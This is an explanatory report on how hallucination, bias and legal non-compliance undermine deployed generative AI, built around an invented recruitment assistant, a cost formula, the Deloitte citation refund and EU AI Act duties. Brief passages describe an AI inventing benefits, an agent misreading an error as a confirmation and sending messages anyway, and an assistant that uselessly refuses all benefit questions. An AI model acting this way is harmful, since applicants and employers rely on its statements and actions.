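# Hallucination, bias and legal non-compliance in deployed generative AI: what they cost, and how to measure and reduce them

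## What counts as failure in a generative AI application

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Most text products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of writing which words are likely to follow which. A generative AI application is a product or service built around such a model, such as a help-desk chatbot or a program that summarises medical notes, and includes its instructions, data sources, tools and checks. Three kinds of failure can leave such an application with no practical value. It can state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), treat groups of people unequally without good reason (bias), or put the organisation behind it in breach of the law (non-compliance).

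The example here is an invented employer, and all figures about it are invented too. It receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it builds a recruitment assistant. The assistant answers applicants' questions about vacancies, pay and benefits in a chat window on the careers page. Out of the applicants' sight, it also summarises every application and scores it from 0 to 100, and the recruiters use the scores to decide whom to invite.

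### The parts of an application

Suppose an applicant asks in the chat window whether the company pays for childcare. The employer's developers have written standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that accompany every question: be polite, discuss only jobs at this company, rely on the staff handbook. A search program then looks through the employer's documents and adds passages that seem relevant, a step called retrieval. The model may also call a tool, such as a program that looks up whether a vacancy is still open. The model then drafts an answer, and a check, such as a list of forbidden topics or a second model, either lets the draft through or blocks it. If the answer gets through, the applicant reads it and may act on it.

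Each of these parts can fail even when the model works well, and a better model would not fix those failures. If the search program fetches last year's handbook, the model will accurately describe a benefit that the company has since abolished. If the check blocks any message containing the word "disability", a disabled applicant who asks about wheelchair access gets no answer. If a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60 without opening a single application, the recruiter is treating a rough guide as a final decision.

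System prompts deserve particular suspicion because they are easy to write and few people see them. *Position is Power* (2025) treats them as a source of bias in themselves, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to the effects of describing the audience in them. The user matters just as much. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which someone had presented AI-invented information in court. In each case they recorded two failures, the false output and the user's failure to verify it, and judged that the harm would not have occurred without both.

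Testing a model alone therefore gives only limited evidence of how an application will fail. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, reviewed research published between late 2022 and the end of 2025 and found plenty of tests for bias and toxic language, but few for failures of whole systems in which a model uses tools. European law also distinguishes models from systems. As the law firm William Fry explains, some duties apply to the general-purpose model and others to the system built on it.

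### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The recruitment assistant hallucinates when it says that the company pays half of all childcare costs, although the company offers no such benefit.

That definition covers two kinds of error. A factual error contradicts real-world facts, while an unfaithful statement contradicts the documents or instructions that the system received, or has no support in them. The childcare answer contains both, but an answer can easily have one without the other. Suppose the handbook still promises 28 days of leave, but the company raised the figure to 30 in the spring. An assistant that answers "28" is faithful to the handbook but wrong. If the model learned the new figure from a news article during training and answers "30", its answer is correct but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025)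 gives a similar example, in which the model correctly answers that Google was founded in 1998, although the input text says 2001.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as researchers have applied it to new tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers who worked on summaries then applied it to any passage the source didn't support, even a true one. As models began to answer open questions without a source, the word came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world. The paper gives an example where these definitions conflict. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination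 because the text doesn't support it, while someone who studies factual questions would not, because the answer is true.

They require the tester to write down what counts as true before testing. The tester specifies a reference world $W$ (the facts that count), a view (the part of $W$ that the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function $T$ then labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output $y$ to an input $x$ hallucinates if and only if it contains a claim $c$ for which $T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$. For the recruitment assistant, $W$ would be the benefits that the company currently offers, the view would be the passages that the search program fetched, and a sensible policy would let those passages override anything the model learned in training. The outdated handbook creates a gap between the view and the world, which no change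 to the model will close.

Under this definition, a claim that the reference world neither confirms nor contradicts is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination. If the tester uses the handbook as the reference world and it does not mention childcare, the invented benefit may not be counted, unless the tester also treats the handbook as complete. An applicant could still turn down another job because of that benefit, so the wider definition, which includes unsupported statements, is safer for an employer.

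Technical papers also call hallucinations "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they don't all define these terms the same way. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests, instead measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates factuality from faithfulness, and counts an answer as unfaithful if it ignores an instruction or contradicts itself. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a test measures. An employer can therefore learn little from a supplier's claim of 40% fewer hallucinations without knowing which kind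 the supplier counted and what it measured them against.

### Bias

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats, describes or serves groups of people. If a nursing post requires a licence, giving a lower score to applicants without one is not bias. A single odd result does not establish bias either, because a language model can give different outputs to the same input. But if an employer submitted the same application many times under two names that suggest different ethnic origins, and one name averaged 78 points and the other 71, the gap would be bias, because nothing in the job explains it.

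This is bias in a decision. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) calls the damage allocative harm, meaning that a group loses access to opportunities, information or money. Bias can also appear in the content. The assistant's summaries might describe men as "decisive" and women with the same career as "supportive", which is stereotyping even if their scores are equal. Bias can also affect the quality of the service. If the chat window answers well in English and badly in Polish, Polish speakers have to rephrase their questions or give up, and the playbook counts that extra labour as a harm.

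*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same three kinds, while *Position is Power* counts unequal quality of service as allocative harm. This difference in classification matters little. *Reflections* also makes a stronger claim, that unequal allocation follows directly from biased representation. This may describe where the inequality often comes from, but it is riskier to rely on. Scores need a separate test, because an employer who used the claim to guide testing might read a few hundred summaries, find no demeaning words, and conclude that the scores were fair.

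### Non-compliance

Non-compliance is failure to meet a legal duty that applies to the system or to the organisation that makes or uses it. Sometimes an output causes the breach, and a better output would prevent it. For example, the assistant gives applicants of one ethnic origin lower scores and the employer rejects them because of those scores, or a summary reveals another applicant's medical history.

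Other breaches concern procedure. They can occur even when every output is right, so measuring accuracy does not detect them. Suppose the chat window answers every question correctly but is labelled "Anna from the recruitment team", with a photograph, so applicants believe they are writing to a person. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of such a system must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use counts as a provider, so the employer cannot shift the duty to the company that supplied the model.

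The assistant's scoring function brings further procedural duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Most duties for such uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

One event can be more than one kind of failure. The unequal scores are bias and may also be unlawful discrimination. But the kinds don't always occur together. An organisation can break a disclosure rule without misleading anyone about the job, and publishing an unpleasant stereotype may not break any law.

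### How failure removes the value

The most obvious failure is an output that is useless or harmful. For example, an applicant might accept a job because of a benefit that does not exist, or a good candidate might never get an interview. Excessive caution is also a failure, because an assistant that avoids false statements about benefits by declining every question about them is useless.

A less visible loss is the time spent checking for errors. Suppose a recruiter needs six minutes to read an application and one minute to read the assistant's summary. The tool saves her five minutes per application, as long as she trusts it. But if one summary in fifty contains an invented qualification and she can't tell which one, she has to compare all fifty with the originals. That takes about as long as reading the applications did, so an error rate of only 2% eliminates the time saved. If she skips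 the checking, the applicants bear the consequences of the errors instead.

Finally, the employer may have to withdraw the system, or may never get permission to launch it. A works council, a regulator or the employer's own lawyers can stop an assistant even if its answers are excellent. The employer then loses the benefit of even the parts that worked. The cost of each of these losses depends on the case.

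### When the system acts

So far the assistant has only produced text for people to read. Now the employer connects it to the calendar and the mail server so that it can book interviews and send rejections. Systems like this, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, are called agents.

Hallucination then includes actions as well as sentences. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MIRAGE-Bench, tests for actions that don't fit the instructions, the record of earlier steps or what the system can observe of its surroundings. The correct answer can also change while the system is running. "Your interview is on Tuesday at ten" is true only if the calendar program accepted the booking a moment ago, so a test can't rely on a fixed list of correct answers. One mistake can also lead to others. If the model misreads an error message as a confirmation, it may go on to invite the panel, reserve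 a room and tell a rival candidate that the slot has gone.

An agent can have all the facts right and still choose a bad plan. Liu and colleagues separate such planning errors from hallucinations because they need different repairs. For the employer, the biggest change is having to check an agent's decision before the agent acts on it. A recruiter can read a wrong summary and discard it, but a rejection letter sent by an agent reaches the applicant before anyone has checked it.

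### How researchers sort failures, and what the public notices

Hallucination, bias and non-compliance are categories for people responsible for a product. Researchers tend to classify risks by origin. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue, which groups risks by whether they arise from the input, the model's processing, the output or something non-technical, and lists hallucination under output.

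Li and colleagues derived 14 failure modes, in four groups, from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI. Failures of use appeared in 301 incidents, failures of development and evaluation in 118, failures of design in 112 and failures of release in 9, with some incidents in more than one group. Malicious use alone, much of it involving deepfakes, accounted for 198 incidents, and hallucination for 56.

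Some of the recruitment assistant's faults fit this scheme better than others. The invented benefit is a hallucination. The unequal scores come closest to "poor quality training data" (25 incidents), which includes data reflecting social prejudice. "Anna" resembles "undisclosed or unwelcome use" (80 incidents), where people expected a human. The scheme has no separate category for breaking the law.

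These counts come from databases of single events that somebody reported, so they don't measure frequency. Li and colleagues warn that harm which builds up gradually is unlikely to appear in them. An example of such harm is a scoring system that takes a few points off one group in each of ten thousand applications.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, surveyed 960 people in the United States, most of them in August 2025, to find out how well ordinary people recognise these failures. The survey used 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 failure modes. It left out two of the original 14 modes: the resources that AI consumes, which rarely show in a single conversation, and weakness against hostile prompts, which overlapped with other modes. Each participant saw one scenario.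 Some read only what the user wanted from Waso and had to imagine what might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, and judged how likely it was.

Of the answers from participants who had to imagine a failure, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. Few participants thought of how developers collect data or of developers leaving a model's limits unclear. Asked about the technology's abilities in general, 54.8% said only positive things, and one described AI as "non biased and fact based". The consequences people feared depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. For the same reasoning failure, they feared false beliefs when Waso was helping with a trivia quiz and physical injury when it was suggesting a nut-free dinner.

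The participants were not representative of the American public, since about 85% had used ChatGPT, against 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which makes it harder to see users as being at fault. The pattern is still believable, because people named what they could see in an output. An applicant can notice a clumsy answer, and will eventually notice that the childcare money never arrives. But an applicant cannot tell from a single score that the same application would have earned seven more points under another name, so the employer cannot rely on complaints to reveal the difference.

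## Working out what failures cost

Whether the recruitment assistant is worth running depends on how much its right answers earn and how much its wrong ones lose. The employer can estimate this before building anything, starting with guesses and replacing them with measurements later.

### A formula for net value

Net value is the value of the right outputs, minus the cost of checking, minus the number of undetected errors times the average loss from each:

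$$V = N(1-e)v - C - uL$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs in a period, $e$ the share that are wrong, $v$ the value of a right output, $C$ the cost of checking, $u$ the number of errors that nobody catches, and $L$ the average loss from such an error.

The figures in this example are invented. The chat window on the careers page gives 10,000 answers a month. Each right answer saves a little over three minutes of a recruiter's time, which is worth €2 at €36 an hour. Three per cent of the answers are wrong. Most wrong answers do the company no damage, but one in twenty costs it €800, perhaps because the company honours a benefit that the assistant made up. The average loss per wrong answer is therefore €40.

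If nobody checks the answers, the 9,700 right ones earn €19,400 and the 300 wrong ones lose €12,000. The net value is €7,400 a month.

The break-even point is the error rate $e$ at which gains equal losses, so $2(1-e) = 40e$, which gives $e = 2/42$, or about 4.8%. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would lose €1,000 a month here.

On the same figures, replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns €2 and avoids a €40 loss, a gain of €42. Cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% would correct 100 answers a month, so the employer could pay up to €4,200 a month for a fix that achieved this.

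### When checking pays

Suppose a recruiter reads each answer before it goes out. Each review takes two minutes and costs €1.20. The recruiter catches 70% of the errors and never rejects a right answer. When the recruiter catches an error, the applicant doesn't get that answer, so it earns nothing and causes no loss.

Checking all 10,000 answers costs €12,000. It catches 210 of the 300 errors, and the remaining 90 cost €3,600. The net value is €19,400 − €12,000 − €3,600 = €3,800, about half of what the employer would earn with no checking.

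A cheaper option is to check only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a program flags a fifth of the answers, such as those about money or those for which the search found no good passage, and the flagged answers contain 60% of the errors. Checking these 2,000 answers costs €2,400. They contain 180 errors, of which the recruiter catches 126. The other 54, plus the 120 errors among the unflagged answers, cost €6,960. The net value is €19,400 − €2,400 − €6,960 = €10,040.

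| | No checking | Check everything | Check the flagged fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of right answers | €19,400 | €19,400 | €19,400 |
| Cost of checking | €0 | €12,000 | €2,400 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 210 | 126 |
| Errors undetected | 300 | 90 | 174 |
| Loss from undetected errors | €12,000 | €3,600 | €6,960 |
| Net value per month | €7,400 | €3,800 | €10,040 |

Checking an answer that has a probability $p$ of being wrong saves $p \times 0.7 \times €40$ on average, or €28 times $p$. That exceeds the €1.20 cost of the check only if $p$ is above about 4.3%. Each check saves an average of €2.52 on flagged answers, 9% of which are wrong, but only €0.42 on the rest, 1.5% of which are wrong. Checking a random fifth of the answers instead would reduce the net value to €6,680, so the whole gain comes from using the flag to choose which answers to check.

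The saving also depends on how many errors the recruiter catches. If she caught fewer than a third of the errors in the flagged answers, checking those answers would cost more than it saved.

In this example, checking every answer would not make sense even if errors were more expensive. It does better than checking only flagged answers only when the average loss passes about €114, and by then both options lose money, so the employer should not launch the assistant at all. This is because each answer is worth little. Where a single output is worth thousands of euros, reading all of it costs little by comparison.

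The scoring function needs its own calculation. A wrong score may cause the employer to miss a good candidate, and because the company never meets that person, the loss doesn't appear on any invoice.

### What the formula leaves out

The smallest omission is the cost of running the model, which the employer can simply subtract, though it is no longer trivial everywhere. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that one in five respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. EY (2026), another consultancy, described senior leaders in the United States weighing cost against value as their bills rose.

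Rare, very large losses are harder to handle, because an average taken from ordinary months leaves them out. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a loss of €200,000. This adds €20 to the average loss per wrong answer, and the unchecked assistant then nets €1,400 a month instead of €7,400. But at 3,600 wrong answers a year, such a loss happens about once in three years, so the first year has a 70% chance of passing without one. After such a year, the employer would probably put the average loss at €40 instead of €60 and see no problem.

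The error rate can also change. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warn in *AI Assurance* that a supplier's update to a model can alter an application's behaviour without any change by its developers, and that thousands of users may receive subtly wrong outputs before anyone notices. A rise from 3% to 5% would turn the employer's profit into a loss.

Lost trust lowers the value of the right answers too. Once applicants hear that the assistant invented a benefit, some will ring the office to confirm whatever it tells them. If a quarter of the right answers lead to such a call, those answers save the recruiters no time, and the net value without checking falls to €2,550.

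Even with all these corrections, the formula covers only the company's money. The applicant who turns down another job because of a childcare payment that doesn't exist may lose far more than €40, and the employer may never pay for it. Suppose each right answer is worth €1 to an applicant and each undetected error costs applicants €100 on average. The company still makes €7,400 a month, while its applicants together lose €20,300. The formula also gives the same result whether the 300 wrong answers reach applicants at random or all go to Polish speakers, so it doesn't show who bears the errors.

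An employer can include court-awarded damages in its average loss, but legal duties don't belong in that calculation. Discrimination is unlawful even if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is less than the employer would gain. It is therefore sensible to rule out every unlawful design first and then compare the net value of the designs that remain.

Banks have a related practice that other employers could adopt. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, describes giving each use of a model a risk rating. The rating depends on how far the business relies on the output, how errors would affect finances, customers, reputation and standing with regulators, how complex the model is, and how feasible the necessary controls are. The rating then determines the minimum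 testing and control. This avoids having to estimate all the costs in money, and high earnings don't exempt a use from the minimum.

### What companies say they have lost

The best-known published figures on losses come from EY (2025), which surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online in the summer of 2025. All had some responsibility for AI at companies with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue, across 21 countries. Of these executives, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above US$1 million. EY put the average loss at US$4.4 million per affected company, which is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for companies of this size.

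The most common problems were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). These are shares of companies that reported each problem, not of the US$4.4 million, so they don't show how much bias or non-compliance cost. Hallucination is not among the three. EY's fuller account, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, gives a figure of 63% for hallucinations or misinformation in Singapore, but the Singapore sample was only 30 executives, according to IT Brief Asia.

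EY's announcement does not include the survey question behind the 99% figure, which matters because other surveys on the same broad subject got very different results. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations, only about 8% reported an AI-related incident, although 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. In the larger survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of using AI and 30% reported inaccuracy, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade-press summary.

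Later surveys cover incidents more than money. IBM (2026) announced that 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East had seen an AI-related incident reach the board or senior leadership. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that this figure comes from executives' reports, not an audit. In a December 2026 survey by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, covered in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 99% reported a problem or near miss with an AI agent in the previous year. EY did not ask how serious these were, but a smaller EY survey in the United States did set a threshold for severity. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 36% of the companies using or piloting agents had suffered an incident with material negative effects.

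| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | 975 executives of large companies | Financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, 2026, in EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% |
| IBM, 2026 | 3,221 executives at employers with 1,000 or more staff | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders | 80% |
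| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,993 people at all levels | At least one negative consequence of AI use | 51% |
| EY in the United States, 2026, in Neely | 202 decision-makers at large public companies | An incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations | An AI-related incident | About 8% |

Much of the twelvefold difference between the surveys probably comes from what each one counted, since "loss", "near miss" and "incident" cover very different events. The samples differ too. The sponsors, EY, IBM and McKinsey, all sell advice or software for managing AI, so they benefit from finding that nearly every company has a problem. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to check the exact survey questions before relying on them.

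Self-reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed, however the questions are worded, while the formula includes the cost of errors that nobody caught in time. In the December survey, among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 62% of those without EY's recommended controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect. They may believe this, but they could not know about any actions they missed.

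The surveys are decent evidence that large companies often run into trouble with AI and that some of this trouble costs millions. But the employer cannot work out the €40 from them, because that requires the loss per wrong answer, and the surveys report at best a loss per company, without the number of outputs behind it.

### The Deloitte refund

A single documented case can give a better idea of how a loss comes about. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it.

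Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* shows that a senior official sent Deloitte a journalist's list on 22 August and asked for a reply the same day. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages in total. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, did not appear to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney had the wrong title. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

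Deloitte told Australia's finance department on 2 September that its staff had used generative AI for two small publishing tasks: completing and formatting citations, and summarising a legal case. It accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI for a different purpose, analysing computer code. One of its officials wrote back that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes but had never told the department that AI was the cause.

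On 8 September she asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She cited the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI. The refund can't be counted purely as a cost of hallucination, because part of the complaint concerned disclosure.

Deloitte carried out a review under its chief risk officer and sent a corrected report on 26 September. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations stood, and they may well have. But the department had bought an independent assurance review, and invented books in the footnotes give readers good reason to doubt the rest of it. The official wrote that the errors "risk undermining the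 substance and credibility" of the analysis.

The department later confirmed that Deloitte had repaid more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. The refund is only the visible part of the loss, because Deloitte also paid for the internal review and senior people's time, and newspapers abroad reported the story. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed the Australian refund alongside a similar case involving a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

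Having AI tidy the citations can hardly have saved more than some hours of junior staff time. Looking up each cited book in a library catalogue would have cost about the same and caught the worst errors. Unlike in the chat window case, checking every reference is plainly the right policy here, because a single output was worth A$440,000. An average loss per error would have been of little use to Deloitte.

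### Gains despite the errors

Applications that make errors may still make money overall. Almost all the executives in EY's 2025 survey reported losses, but they also reported benefits: 79% saw gains in efficiency and productivity, 54% in revenue growth and 48% in cost savings. EY did not calculate the net effect, so a company that lost US$4 million and saved US$20 million would be counted among both those reporting losses and those reporting benefits.

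Tinkoff and colleagues come closer to a net figure. They surveyed 1,719 people at all levels in May and June 2026. Of those who use AI in their own work, 80% ticked "Improves my productivity" when asked which effects on a list matched their experience with AI at work. They could tick it without deducting the time a colleague spends correcting the output. In the same survey, only 37% attributed any rise in their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before.

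Profit is the better measure because it already reflects corrections, refunds and running costs. But many respondents were probably guessing about their employer's accounts, and a company that sees no effect on profit hasn't necessarily lost anything. The gap between 80% and 37% would make sense if people save time at their desks and part of that saving is lost elsewhere, but the survey doesn't show where.

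Companies that do well also seem to check selectively. In its 2025 survey, McKinsey identified 109 respondents who said AI had brought significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Their organisations were more likely than others to have fixed rules for when a person must validate a model's output, and this was among the practices that most distinguished them. This is consistent with the arithmetic for checking only the flagged fifth of outputs. But well-run companies may both write such rules and make money for other reasons.

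The formula undervalues the assistant in one way. It counts a €40 loss for each of the assistant's errors but assumes that the recruiters who previously answered questions made none. If they were wrong 1% of the time, at the same average loss, their 100 errors a month cost the company €4,000. Including that avoided loss raises the value of the unchecked assistant from €7,400 to €11,400 a month.

The employer can measure this itself. For one month, it could randomly send half the questions to the assistant and half to recruiters, so that neither side gets the easier ones. It would record all the time anyone spends on each half, including corrections and follow-up calls, and grade a sample of both sets of answers against the same handbook. With 5,000 answers on each side, the trial would show the time saved and the difference in error rates fairly well. It would almost certainly miss the €200,000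 loss, so the employer has to estimate that loss separately and decide whether it could afford it.

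## Finding out which legal duties apply

Before the employer can rule out unlawful designs, it has to know which laws apply to its recruitment assistant. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 has the longest list of duties, and it sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Most of its rules on recruitment software don't apply yet, but older laws on personal data and discrimination already do.

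### Classifying the assistant

Six facts determine what the AI Act requires, and checking them in this order saves work: whether the software is an AI system, what role the employer has, whether the Act bans the use, whether the use is high-risk, whether the system talks to people or generates content, and whether it is built on a general-purpose model.

The Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (*Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition in a note). The assistant fits this definition. A rule that a developer wrote by hand, such as "reject nursing applicants without a licence", probably falls outside it, though equality law still applies to the rule.

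The next question is whether the employer is a provider, a deployer or both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority at work. This employer built the assistant for its own recruiters, so it is both and owes both sets of duties. If it had bought a finished recruitment product instead, it would owe only the deployer's duties, which are much lighter.

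The employer could lose that advantage by accident. If it bought a general office chatbot and had recruiters score applications with it, the chatbot would become a high-risk system and the employer would become its provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, obliges the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer should check for such a restriction before recruiters enter any CVs.

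Some uses of AI are illegal however well the system works. The European Commission lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Scoring applications against a job description is not on the list, but an add-on that judged applicants' nervousness from their faces in video interviews could well be illegal. The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It can also apply to the provider of an ordinary image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

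The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes recruitment systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states the general principle that a system's intended purpose determines its class, regardless of human involvement. Having a recruiter approve every rejection therefore doesn't exempt the employer from the rules.

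A provider can exempt a system that has a listed purpose but does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The European Commission's examples are scheduling interviews, acknowledging applications by email and checking a professional licence against an official register. The provider must still register an exempt system in an EU database, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) explains. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so it can't apply to the scoring function.

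The assistant's other functions are harder to classify. The summaries are very likely high-risk too, although a summary on its own looks like preparatory work. The European Commission's draft guidelines count linked modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, and the recruiters read each summary next to its score. The chat window can stay outside the high-risk class as long as it is separable, which it would no longer be if the employer awarded points for asking keen questions in the chat. Booking interviews is exempt by itself, but an agent that books interviews for everyone who scores above 60 and sends rejections to everyone else belongs to the high-risk system. The Commission issued these guidelines for consultation in May 2026, so details may change.

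The transparency rules apply to the chat window because it interacts with people and generates text. As the provider, the employer must make clear that "Anna" is a machine and mark its output as artificially generated in a machine-readable form.

Finally, the assistant uses a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) that another company trained. The employer doesn't take over that company's duties merely by sending prompts to the model, but it does need the company's cooperation. The European Union now requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider of a high-risk system needs. Publishers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. An employer that downloads such a model may struggle to find anyone to sign the agreement.

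### What the duties require

The AI Act does not set a maximum share of false statements for chatbots or any other kind of system.

Article 15 is the nearest thing to a limit. It requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must state the level and how it is measured in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Nobody has yet set the appropriate level for scoring job applications. Article 15 doesn't apply to the separate chat window, so even if a third of its answers about benefits were wrong, the employer would still comply with the AI Act, provided it met the transparency rules.

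A declared level of accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the employer declares that 97% of the sentences in its summaries are correct. If a summary has 20 sentences and the errors fall independently, about 46% of summaries contain at least one error. Accuracy is even harder to define for the scores, because an application has no true score. The employer might measure how often the assistant and two experienced recruiters would invite the same people, but this counts the recruiters' prejudices as correct answers. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. This would matter if the employer retrained the assistant on its recruiters' past invitations, since the assistant's scores had influenced those.

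The same article of the Act is also vague about robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in its requirements on both.

Article 10, on data, is the main provision on bias. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and act on them. Under strict conditions, providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to do this. Like Article 15, Article 10 sets no numerical threshold, so a seven-point gap between two names is not automatically a breach. If a provider develops a system without training a model, the article applies only to the test data. It isn't clear whether this narrower rule covers an employer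 that writes prompts for a model somebody else trained. Either way, the employer needs a representative set of test applications.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who rejects everyone the system scores below 60 without opening their applications isn't overseeing it, and realistically neither is one whose manager allows only thirty seconds per application.

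The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer would normally be exempt, but a city council using the same assistant would have to do the assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

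The transparency duties in Article 50 are the only ones here that apply to the chat itself, and they do little about false statements. Telling an applicant that she is talking to a machine may lead her to check its answer about childcare, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

### The dates

The rules on recruitment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months.

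| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual imagery, and content marking for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
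| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

If a high-risk system is lawfully put into service before the high-risk rules' start date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An employer that begins scoring applications in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for as long as it keeps the same design. This may not be long, because suppliers retire old language models, and replacing the model could well count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

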